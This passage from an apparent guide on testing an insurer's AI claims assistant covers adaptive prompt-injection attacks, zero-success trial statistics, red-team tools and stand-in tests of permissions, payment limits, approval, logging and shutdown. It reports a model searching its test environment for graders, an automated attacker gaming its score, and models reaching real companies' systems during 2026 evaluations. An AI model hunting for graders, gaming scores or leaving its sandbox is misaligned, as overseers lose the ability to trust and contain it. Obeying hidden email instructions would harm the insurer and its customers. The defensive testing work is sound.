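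In the register, the insurer can mark the first half of A2 (that the file is the publisher's) as passed. For the second half, it should list the tests that found no backdoor and leave the entry open. The insurer then has to design the rest of the system assuming that the model might one day request refunds it shouldn't, which makes the payment limit in A5 more valuable than another month of searching the weights.

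## Testing assumptions about the model under attack

Entry A3 in the insurer's register is the assumption that the input filter stops instructions hidden in emails. The insurer already expects it to be false as written, so the test has to measure how often the filter fails and how hard an attacker has to work to get past it.

The obvious method is to collect malicious emails that have fooled other systems, send them to the assistant and count how many succeed. This is a static test, because the attacks are not adapted to the defence. It takes little effort to run and repeat, but it usually makes a defence look much better than it is.

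### Why known attacks flatter a defence

Researchers first learned this from image classifiers. An attacker can fool a classifier by using its gradient to find small changes to a picture that push the output towards a wrong answer. In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described how a defence can hide the gradient, which stalls standard attacks but leaves the model just as easy to fool by other means. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper and a 2020 paper by Florian Tramèr and others as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break published defences.

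Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules) with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Their automated attackers proposed a malicious text, scored the system's response and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also competed to defeat some of the defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

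Four of the defences were filters like the insurer's. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated environments where an agent handles things like messages, files and travel bookings, some of which contain malicious instructions. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Filter | Success of a known attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
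|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

In a static test, PIGuard would have looked perfect. Static results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, were even more misleading. With no filter, the known attack never succeeded against it, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A team that had run only the static test might have decided it didn't need a filter.

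These percentages give the share of scenarios in which the automated attacker found at least one working text within 800 tries, so they do not mean that nine in ten malicious emails would succeed. For the four filters in the table, the median number of tries before the first success was between 21 and 46. The attacker also received each filter's confidence score, which a dishonest claimant would not normally see. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, but somebody who wants £200 could realistically send 46 emails.

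The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar gap in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted earlier attacks well. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's name for indirect prompt injection against a system that can take actions. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using some of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

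### The steps of a sound test

The testers should first write down what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its numerical scores, and those who see only its output. The insurer's claimant falls between these groups, because they have the base model's weights but see only the finished assistant's replies and whether the insurer pays.

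Assuming that attackers know too much is safer than assuming they know too little. One of the 12 defences relied on a hidden check that attackers were not supposed to know about. Automated attacks on it succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when the attacker did. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence.

The next step is to decide what counts as a successful attack, before anyone sees a result. This choice affects the measured success rate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user no sign of it. By this standard, the success rate against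 Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5%. The agent took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly half of those did not count as successes because its final answer failed the other criteria. The insurer loses £200 whether or not the assistant mentions the refund, so the insurer should count every refund request that reaches the test payment system and that a claims handler would have refused.

The insurer should also report different kinds of harm separately. When CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely, as did the damage each would have done. An average success rate for attacks that cause false refunds and attacks that leak medical details would be equally hard to interpret.

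Someone should read a sample of the results too. Nasr and colleagues found that the automatic scoring was sometimes wrong, and had people judge the appeals. One of their automated attackers also learned to raise its score without defeating the defence.

Testers must also measure ordinary performance, because a filter that blocks every email would get a perfect security score. PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks better than the other filters in the table, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The insurer could run 500 genuine claims through the assistant with and without the filter, compare the decisions, and measure the time staff spend on blocked emails.

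Finally, the developers should not see all the tests. If the testers write 400 malicious emails, they might give the developers 100 to adjust the filter and keep 300 to measure it. Once the developers have changed the filter in response to those 300, the testers need new ones. Gray Swan, the company that ran the hijacking competition, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and it also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

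Training agents on more attacks during development does not necessarily make them more secure. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that such training left agents easier to hijack.

The tests should also be inaccessible to the model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biology test in which Beam, an open-weight model, searched its test environment for files that might contain a grader or the expected answers but found nothing useful. The insurer can prevent this problem by keeping the scoring program and the unused emails on a different machine.

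### Testing before the finished model exists

The insurer can take nearly all these steps before the assistant is finished. Once it has confirmed that the test environment cannot reach live payments or the internet (A6), it can give each candidate base model a short system prompt and a simulated payment system, then run the same attacks on each model.

Attack success rates in the competition varied widely between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's score on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks against it, and the correlation could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, so the insurer can't assume that the most capable model will resist attacks best.

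The next test uses a partly trained version. The insurer can reuse the clean model from its 2,000-email trial for A2 in an early test of A3, to check whether training on customers' emails has made the model obviously more obedient to them.

The developers can also test the filter without any model. They send it malicious and genuine emails and count how many of each it blocks. This may take only an afternoon, and it lets them reject a bad filter before anybody spends time connecting it to the assistant.

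### Which early results carry over

Failures in early tests carry over to the finished system better than passes do. If a malicious email gets past the filter when the filter is tested alone, it will get past the same filter in the finished assistant, because the filter reads the email before the model does. A blocked email is weaker evidence, since the attacker can rewrite it.

The insurer also can't multiply the separate results for the filter and the base model to get the attack success rate for the whole system. If the filter misses 10% of malicious emails and the model obeys 10% of them, multiplying gives 1%. But an email subtle enough to pass the filter may also be the kind the model obeys, so the true rate could be as high as 10%. An adaptive attacker will look for those emails.

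The same filter can perform quite differently depending on the model it protects. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks on systems using the PIGuard filter succeeded in 71% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro but 49% with GPT-5 Mini. If the insurer changes its base model after choosing a filter, it should test the filter again with the new model.

A small or partly trained version may also be weaker than the finished model, so attacks that work on it may fail later. Dziemian and colleagues tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.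 The insurer's testers should therefore save every attack that works on their strongest candidate, because it will probably work on weaker ones too.

Fine-tuning adds further uncertainty. Meta SecAlign is a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 that its developers fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The known attack succeeded against it in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% for the original, so a static test would have shown a large improvement. But the success rate of adaptive attacks fell only from 100% to 96%. The insurer will fine-tune for accuracy on claims instead, which could make the model more or less resistant.

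Even changing one of a model's settings can invalidate a test result. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco compared single-prompt attacks with conversations in which the attacker responds to each refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on.

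Testing with conversations instead of single prompts also changed the ranking of the models. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. If claimants can reply to the assistant's emails, the insurer should choose its base model by testing candidates in conversations, with the settings it intends to use.

### What 300 unsuccessful attacks can show

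Suppose the testers send the 300 unseen emails and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have happened to occur in the test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is:

(1 − p)^n

The testers set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p to find the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result. With 300 attempts, p is about 0.01. If the true rate were more than 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

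A rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can send more than one email. The chance that at least one of m emails succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Attempts without a success | Highest likely success rate (95% confidence) | Chance that 100 emails succeed at least once at that rate |
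|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The insurer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be fairly sure that an attacker with 100 emails had no more than a one in ten chance of succeeding. The test would have to be automated, because a person could not write that many emails by hand. The register should give the number of attempts along with the result.

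### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker's emails are like the ones in the test. Neither assumption is safe.

The 300 emails may contain far fewer than 300 ideas. In the hijacking competition, one group of 63 successful attacks differed only slightly from one another, but together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz warns that a large collection of red-team discoveries may contain one attack repeated many times. If the insurer's testers wrote 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeeded or failed together, the 300 emails would amount to only ten attempts. The highest likely success rate would then be 26% rather than 1%.

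An attacker whose email works will also send a very similar one next time. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families, which were among the most resistant. If the insurer's attacker makes 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate, they will get one £200 refund on average. If they instead find a working email on the 40th attempt and reuse it for the other 60, with half succeeding, they will collect about 31 refunds worth £6,200 in total, which is within the £10,000 daily limit in A5.

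An overall rate can also hide which tasks are vulnerable. Fewer than one in 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the competitors defeated it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that they had found all the weaknesses.

Treating attempts as independent can also exaggerate the danger. When CAISI repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, and repeating the same attack helped little on the harder ones.

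The insurer therefore needs an adaptive test as well as the 300 emails. It could give two testers a week, full knowledge of the filter and access to the assistant's replies, and record how many tries they need to get their first false refund. If they succeed on the 45th try, A3 is false, even though all 300 prepared emails failed. The register should contain both results, because together they cover careless and determined attackers. Someone still has to decide whether the insurer can accept that risk, which will depend on how well the payment system limits the damage.

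### What recent results add

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored too well on the common robustness tests for the tests to be informative. In response, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models and improves as they learn to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026, was more than 97% accurate on several tests of indirect prompt injection, and that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it.

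The 0.05% figure may understate the risk because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. An unfamiliar type of attacker might succeed more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Both the 0.05% and 3.8% figures come from OpenAI, which made the model.

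Outside tests also cover newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of defeating the chemical weapons safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. Those attacks were jailbreaks, so the insurer can't use the results to predict what a hidden instruction in a claim would do. Reflection AI had Gray Swan test Beam for prompt injection before release, which is more relevant to a company choosing an open-weight model. The insurer would still have to run its own test, because Gray Swan has not tested the insurer's claims assistant.

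### Automated attackers and human red teams

In 2025, people as a group were still better attackers than automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 tries per scenario. However, hundreds of people had entered the competition, and the search had only one run per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, with 75%, and two did worse.

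By July 2026, the best automated attacker seemed to have overtaken human red teamers. On OpenAI's copy of the hijacking competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. But OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red, so the insurer will have to use weaker tools.

Human testing need not be very expensive. The hijacking competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each, excluding staff and computing costs. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* offered $20,000, including $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The insurer could similarly offer its claims handlers a small prize for the first false refund, since they know which claims look plausible and an automated tool lacks that knowledge.

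Human attackers' results are harder to repeat, though. In one challenge, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. It seems more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or tried harder on one of them, than that the filter made the system weaker. Automated attacks are easier to repeat under the same conditions, but their results also vary a lot between runs.

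It makes sense to run automated attacks after every change and to bring in human testers before important decisions, such as choosing a base model or releasing the final one. Testers should save each attack that works and rerun it on later versions. Many attacks work only about half the time, so one failed attempt doesn't show that the problem is fixed. An attack that still works half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so five reruns are a reasonable minimum.

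### Choosing testing tools

The NCSC lists four sets of open source tools for automated testing: Counterfit, CleverHans, the tools from GARD (a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA), and AI Verify, which checks AI systems against a set of governance principles. The NCSC does not mention prompt injection or agents in its descriptions of these tools. CleverHans, for example, would be better suited to the small fraud-scoring model the insurer might build than to an assistant that reads letters.

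An official list may include tools that nobody maintains anymore. Before adopting a tool, the insurer should check its last release date, whether the maintainers answer bug reports and whether it works with the insurer's chosen model. An old tool may still be adequate for a conventional classifier, but for a language model, a set of attacks that nobody has updated for a year is just another static test.

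AgentDojo is closer to what the insurer needs. CAISI's staff spent several days correcting faults in its scenarios and adding malicious tasks, then published their version, which NIST describes in *AgentDojo-Inspect*. This version runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. NIST last modified the catalogue entry in February 2025, so the insurer should check this tool's age too. Dziemian and colleagues have also released the scenarios from their competition and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but they withheld most of the other attacks.

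Microsoft's red team attacks generative systems with PyRIT, its open source framework, which is a more natural choice for the insurer than Counterfit. Booth and colleagues mention Dioptra, NIST's testbed for security evaluations of machine learning. A testbed helps a team run experiments and compare results, but the team still has to supply the attacks.

None of these tools comes with an insurer's claim files. AgentDojo has a banking environment, but Nasr and colleagues left it out of their tests because they thought it less realistic than the others. The insurer should use an existing tool to send the emails and record the results, and have its own staff write the claims.

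## Testing assumptions about the system around the model

A determined tester will probably get at least one false refund out of the insurer's assistant. How much that costs depends on the claims database, the payment system and the people who run them. Principle 1.2 of the NCSC's machine learning principles therefore calls for developers to consider what would happen to the wider system if the model failed or was attacked. The insurer can test much of this before it trains anything, because the payment system handles a refund request the same way whichever program sends it.

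### The stand-in model

A stand-in model is a simple program, with no machine learning, that takes the model's place during testing and returns the most harmful outputs possible. It receives the same inputs as the finished assistant and can make the same requests to other software. A developer could write one in a day or two. The simplest version requests a £200 refund every time it receives an email.

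It is reasonable to assume that the model will do the worst thing it can. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that when software acts on a model's output, prompt injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools. Using a stand-in for the model gives the tester that access.

The result of a test with a real model depends on both how often the model complies with malicious requests and what the other software then permits. If the model refuses every malicious request, the testers may never discover that the payment system has no daily limit. A stand-in avoids this problem because it never refuses. Its results also remain valid after the insurer retrains the model, provided that nobody has changed the surrounding software or the model's access to it.

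To design the test, the team lists everything the model can read or do, then writes the worst request it can think of for each item. The insurer's model can only look up a claim file, reply to a customer and request a refund. The stand-in should also imitate ordinary faults, such as giving no answer, answering ten minutes late or requesting a refund of minus £200.

The method can't show how likely any of this is, and a script tests only the cases its author thought of. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little supervision, may combine tools in unexpected sequences. Australia's national cyber security centre wrote this guide with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. After the script has finished, the insurer could have a security tester operate the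 stand-in by hand for a day to look for such combinations.

### Checking the test environment first

The insurer must first test A6, the assumption that the test environment cannot reach live payments or the internet, because if it is false, the stand-in could issue real refunds.

A network engineer can test A6 with a short script that tries to connect to the live payment system, the company's email server and a few public websites. The script should run on the machine that will run the model, under the same user account, because another machine may have different network rules. Any successful connection proves A6 false. The engineer should also run the script on an ordinary office computer, where some of the connections ought to succeed. If they all fail there too, the script is broken and the failed connections in the test environment are not evidence for A6.

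Passwords and keys need a separate check. Developers often create a test environment by copying the settings of the live one, and the copy may include a working key to the payment system. Only the network rules would then stop the test environment from using the payment system. In its task on separating environments (PO.5.1), the NIST profile recommends monitoring continuously for secrets stored as plain text. The profile also recommends keeping sensitive data, including data from live systems, only in approved environments. For the insurer, that includes the training environment, which holds up to 2 million customers' emails and, like the test environment, doesn't need an open internet connection.

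A successful check can stop being valid if someone changes a network rule or moves the tests to a different cloud provider. The research organisation METR makes Hawk, software for running AI evaluations. Its documentation warns that Hawk's isolation guarantees do not automatically apply with every provider, and tells users to verify isolation before relying on it. The insurer should run its script at the start of every test session and stop the session if any connection succeeds.

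### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that models being evaluated had gained access to real organisations' systems. All three had used the same outside tester, Irregular.

Anthropic wrongly assumed that the evaluation environments had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, and says that neither knew about the open connection. It says that validating every route to the internet before the evaluations began and monitoring the logs as they ran would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. In a later assessment, which covers a fourth incident, Anthropic also criticises its models' behaviour but says it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

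Meta's incident involved the same false assumption. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces it to a configuration error that gave the model internet access, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had allowed the access by accident. Google's incident happened in May. According to a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google confirmed that Gemini had reached three companies during a test that Irregular ran. A connection check at the start of each session would have exposed the open routes at Anthropic and Meta.

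Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity evaluations call for no internet access by default and a configuration check before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes outside its permitted scope. An automatic monitor now blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices.

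One of the new rules is that testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is an assumption about the environment, and if it is wrong, the model will be working from false information. The insurer could adopt this rule at no cost, but telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for closing the connection.

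A connection check finds routes that somebody left open, but not unknown flaws in the isolation software. After OpenAI disclosed an incident involving such a flaw, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. The insurer's assistant is far less likely to look for such flaws than a model in a hacking exercise, so a daily connection check and a test environment with no live passwords are probably enough.

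Isolating a test environment makes it less realistic. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access provides against its risks. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by building copies of the few systems its assistant uses and filling them with invented customers.

### Six tests with the stand-in

Once A6 passes, the insurer can start using the stand-in. The table lists the main test for each part of the surrounding system, in a sensible order.

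| Part of the system | Assumption | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and data access | The model sees only the sender's claim file (A4) | The stand-in requests another customer's file | It receives any text from that file |
| Limits on actions | A manipulated model can cost at most £10,000 a day (A5) | The stand-in requests £200 for each of 4,000 emails | Payments exceed £10,000 |
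| Checks outside the model | Other software rejects refunds that break the insurer's rules | The stand-in requests refunds on closed or already refunded claims | The payment system accepts one |
| Human approval | Staff will stop a bad refund | Testers mix invented bad requests with genuine ones | Staff approve them, or the requests never reach staff |
| Logging and detection | Somebody will notice an attack within a day | Testers run the refund attack without warning the people who monitor the system | No alert within 24 hours, or gaps in the log |
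| Shutdown and fallback | The insurer can stop the assistant and still handle claims | A manager switches it off halfway through an attack | Refunds continue, or emails go unanswered |

### Permissions and data access

To test A4, the team invents 1,000 claim files and puts a different code word in each. The stand-in saves everything it receives. In the first part, it makes no requests, and the team searches its records for code words from the wrong files. This would reveal a database search that accidentally returns neighbouring files. In the second part, the stand-in asks for other customers' files by claim number.

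If the first part finds nothing but every request in the second part succeeds because the lookup tool accepts any claim number, A4 is false. The finished assistant might request only the right file in normal use, but a hidden instruction could make it request somebody else's.

The best correction is to give the model no lookup tool and have the surrounding software identify the customer, fetch that customer's file and pass it to the model. David C recommends a general rule, taken from an online discussion between two developers, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The assistant could then read only what the claimant could read. ASD's ACSC gives similar examples of overly broad permissions, including a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only its user's.

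The new design adds the assumption that the software identifies the customer correctly. Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email, and two customers sometimes share a claim. The team should send test emails that combine one customer's address with another's claim number and see which file reaches the stand-in. If the software relies on the address alone, the insurer may need customers to log in before the assistant discusses their claims.

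A permission check can also fail because it happens too early. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical customer support system that checks permissions only at startup and keeps relying on that result after an attacker has compromised one of its components. To test for this, the team can withdraw the stand-in's access to a file halfway through a session and have it request the file again. If it still receives the file, the software needs to check permissions on every request.

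This redesign costs more at each later stage. The insurer earlier estimated £20,000 at the start of the project and £150,000 after release. If the developers found the fault after integration but before release, nobody's file would have leaked, but they might already have fine-tuned the model to use the lookup tool. Removing the tool could then require another fine-tuning run and more tests. At the earlier prices, these would add £15,000 and £25,000 to the original £20,000, for a total of £60,000.

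### Limits on actions

The assistant can refund up to £200 for each email, and the insurer receives 4,000 emails a day. When the stand-in requests the maximum for all 4,000, the test payment system pays out £800,000, which is 80 times the £10,000 in A5. Each refund was within the limit, but the developers had never calculated the total.

The team can fix this by adding a second limit, on the day's total. When the team repeats the test, the payment system should pay the first 50 refunds and hold the other 3,950 for staff to review.

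The team then needs to check exactly how the limit works. If the total returns to zero at midnight, the stand-in can request £10,000 at 11.59 p.m. and another £10,000 two minutes later. Limiting the total over any 24-hour period prevents that.

Simultaneous requests are a more common problem. Suppose the system has paid £9,800 and 20 requests arrive at once. If it checks each one against the total before recording any of the others, it will approve them all, bringing the total to £13,800. The stand-in should also send the same request twice, as real software does when it doesn't receive a reply. It should also ask the system to pay a bank account that the customer has never used. Paying refunds only to the original account would make the fraud much less attractive to outsiders.

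Even if the daily limit works perfectly, an attacker who takes £10,000 a day for 30 days gets £300,000, so the insurer also has to detect the theft. An attacker could also use up the limit early each morning and leave honest customers waiting. Allowing each policy only £200 a month would help with both problems, because the attacker would then need 50 policies to reach the daily limit even once.

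Adding the daily limit before integration might cost £2,000, because it is one more rule in a connection that nobody is using yet. After integration, developers would have to change working software, decide what to do with held refunds and repeat the integration tests, which might cost £20,000. Neither case requires retraining, because the limit is enforced outside the model. If the system is released without the limit, a single day's attack could cost £800,000, or 40 times as much as the late redesign. The strongest reason to run this test early is that it costs too little to justify waiting until after release.

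### Checks outside the model

Besides limiting how much the assistant can pay, the system can check which refunds it is allowed to pay. Martin R recommended simple rules for such checks in 2023. The insurer's rules might require that the claim is open, the customer has paid for the policy, and nobody has already refunded the item.

The stand-in should break each rule in turn and also submit false information. Suppose the refund request includes a field called "claim verified", which the model fills in, and the payment system pays if the field is set to "yes". A stand-in that always writes "yes" will get every refund it requests. The check only repeats the model's own answer, even though it looks independent on the diagram. A real check has to look up the claim in the insurer's own records.

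Some developers use a second model to review the first one's decisions, which ASD's ACSC recommends. The second model may catch ordinary mistakes, but if it reads the same letter as the first, a hidden instruction may mislead it too. The insurer can test for the worst case by replacing both models with stand-ins, one that requests refunds and one that approves them. If the fixed rules and the daily limit still hold, the second model is a useful extra. Otherwise, the design's security depends on the second model, which needs its own entry in the register.

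ASD's ACSC advises against relying on any single security mechanism. When a design has several, the team should test each with the others switched off. Otherwise the first mechanism may reject all the bad requests, leaving the others untested.

### Human approval

The next assumption is that a person will notice what the software misses. Requiring approval for all 4,000 emails a day would take too long, since one minute each adds up to 67 hours of staff time. But if only 120 of those emails lead to a refund, one person could check them in four hours, at two minutes each.

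ASD's ACSC says that designers or operators, not the AI system, should decide when an action needs approval. To test whether the design follows this advice, the stand-in should mark its own requests as already approved, label a refund as another kind of payment, and split a large refund into several small ones. If any of these requests avoids the approval queue, the model is in effect deciding which of its actions people will see.

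The team also has to test the staff who approve refunds. It could put 30 invented bad refunds in a queue with 270 genuine ones and count how many of the bad ones the staff approve. The stand-in should attach a plausible but false summary to each bad refund, such as a claim that the customer has sent a receipt. Staff who see only the summary can't discover that the receipt doesn't exist, so they also need to see the customer's letter and the payment record. The team should repeat the test at a busy time, because people who have approved 100 sound refunds in a row may stop reading carefully.

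Experts can also dismiss problems they have been asked to look for. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the insurer's staff approve 12 of the 30 bad refunds, the insurer should assume that requiring staff approval stops about 60% of bad refunds.

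### Logging and detection

The daily limit keeps losses affordable only if somebody notices an attack fairly soon. To test whether somebody would, the team runs the stand-in's refund attack in the test environment and sends the alerts to the people who will monitor the real system, without telling them when the attack will start. Multiplying the daily limit by the number of days until somebody responds gives a rough maximum loss. If a response takes three days, the loss could be £30,000.

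Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so David C recommends looking for failed requests as well as successful ones. The stand-in can imitate this by making 40 refund requests that the payment system rejects and then one that it accepts. A log that records only completed payments would miss the first 40. He also suggests recording the model's full input and output where possible. The log would then contain a second copy of customers' private letters, so the insurer would have to protect it as carefully as the claim files.

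An attacker will want to remove the evidence. ASD's ACSC recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. The stand-in should therefore try to alter the log and delete an entry. Testers can also check whose name the log shows for each refund. If the payment system records every refund under a claims handler's account, an investigator won't be able to separate the assistant's refunds from the handler's own.

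Logs are of little use if nobody reads them in time. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the evaluation incidents the company had reported by then went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had the records, but says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them, after the evaluations had finished. The NIST profile gives High priority to continuous monitoring of development environments (PO.5.3) and recommends automatic alerts when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold.

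### Shutdown and fallback

For the shutdown test, the stand-in sends 500 refund requests, and a manager switches off the assistant while the payment system is still processing them. The team then counts the payments made after the shutdown. If refunds continue because the requests were already in a queue, the switch needs to block payments as well as stop the model. Cancelling the assistant's password for the payment system is usually the surest method because it works even if the assistant keeps running. Somebody who didn't build the system should run the test from the written instructions, since the developers may be unavailable when the insurer needs to shut the assistant down.

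The team should also deliberately break the other parts one at a time to see what happens, a practice known as chaos testing. ASD's ACSC recommends it in the same guide that calls for "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should stop and ask for help when something goes wrong. If the database of past refunds stops responding, the payment system may wait, reject the request or assume that no earlier refund exists. The last option would let an attacker collect the same refund repeatedly during a fault, and developers often choose it without thinking because it keeps the service running.

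The fallback is for staff to answer the emails. At five minutes each, 4,000 emails would take 333 hours, or a full day's work for about 44 people. The insurer may have those people when the assistant first goes live but have moved them to other jobs a year later. A manager who suspects an attack will then hesitate to switch off the only thing answering customers. The insurer could plan to answer only urgent claims by hand, or to keep the assistant drafting replies with its refund powers removed, but it would need to rehearse either plan.

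ASD's ACSC also recommends having a way to return to an earlier version that worked properly. The insurer should keep the previous model, its system prompt and its settings together and time how long it takes to restore them.

### How much use the limits leave

In the NCSC's view, developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection, so these tests all assume that some attacks on the model will succeed. David C advises developers to reduce the likelihood and effects of prompt injection, mainly through fixed safeguards outside the model. He says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

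The six-agency guide is more cautious. It tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A £200 refund might count as low-risk, but claim files contain medical details, which are sensitive. On a strict reading, the insurer should not give the assistant access to those files. The guide also recommends starting with little access and extending it gradually. The insurer could begin with lost-luggage claims and have the assistant only draft replies for a month, then let it refund £20, and move to £200 if the results justify it.

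Tight limits can remove much of what makes an assistant useful. A company buys one so that its staff can do other work, and an assistant that must ask permission for everything may save very little. ASD's ACSC accepts some loss of usefulness and ends its guide by telling organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The objection is fairly weak for the insurer. Under David C's rule, an assistant that reads a claimant's letter should have only the claimant's powers, so it could ask for a refund but not grant one. A person would have to approve all 120 refunds a day, which would take four hours, compared with 333 hours to answer all 4,000 emails by hand. Even if staff had to correct half of the assistant's replies, the insurer would keep a large part of the saving.

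The objection is much stronger for an assistant whose value comes from broad access. An assistant meant to find organised fraud by comparing thousands of claims would be useless if the insurer restricted it to one customer's file. The insurer could let it read many files but give it no way to send messages or move money, so a hidden instruction could at worst produce a misleading report for an investigator. This still leaves a lot of private information in one place, and some companies will reasonably decide against it.

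The insurer can measure how much a limit would get in the way by running the last two years of genuine refunds through the proposed rules and counting how many they would have held up. If the average day has 120 refunds of £60, the total is £7,200, which is under the £10,000 limit. But the count might show that the limit would have held up genuine refunds on 11 days, all of them after storms. The insurer could then let a manager raise the limit for a day, through a system that the assistant can't reach. The stand-in's tests should include trying to raise the limit.

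## Judging the results, retesting and checking another developer's claims

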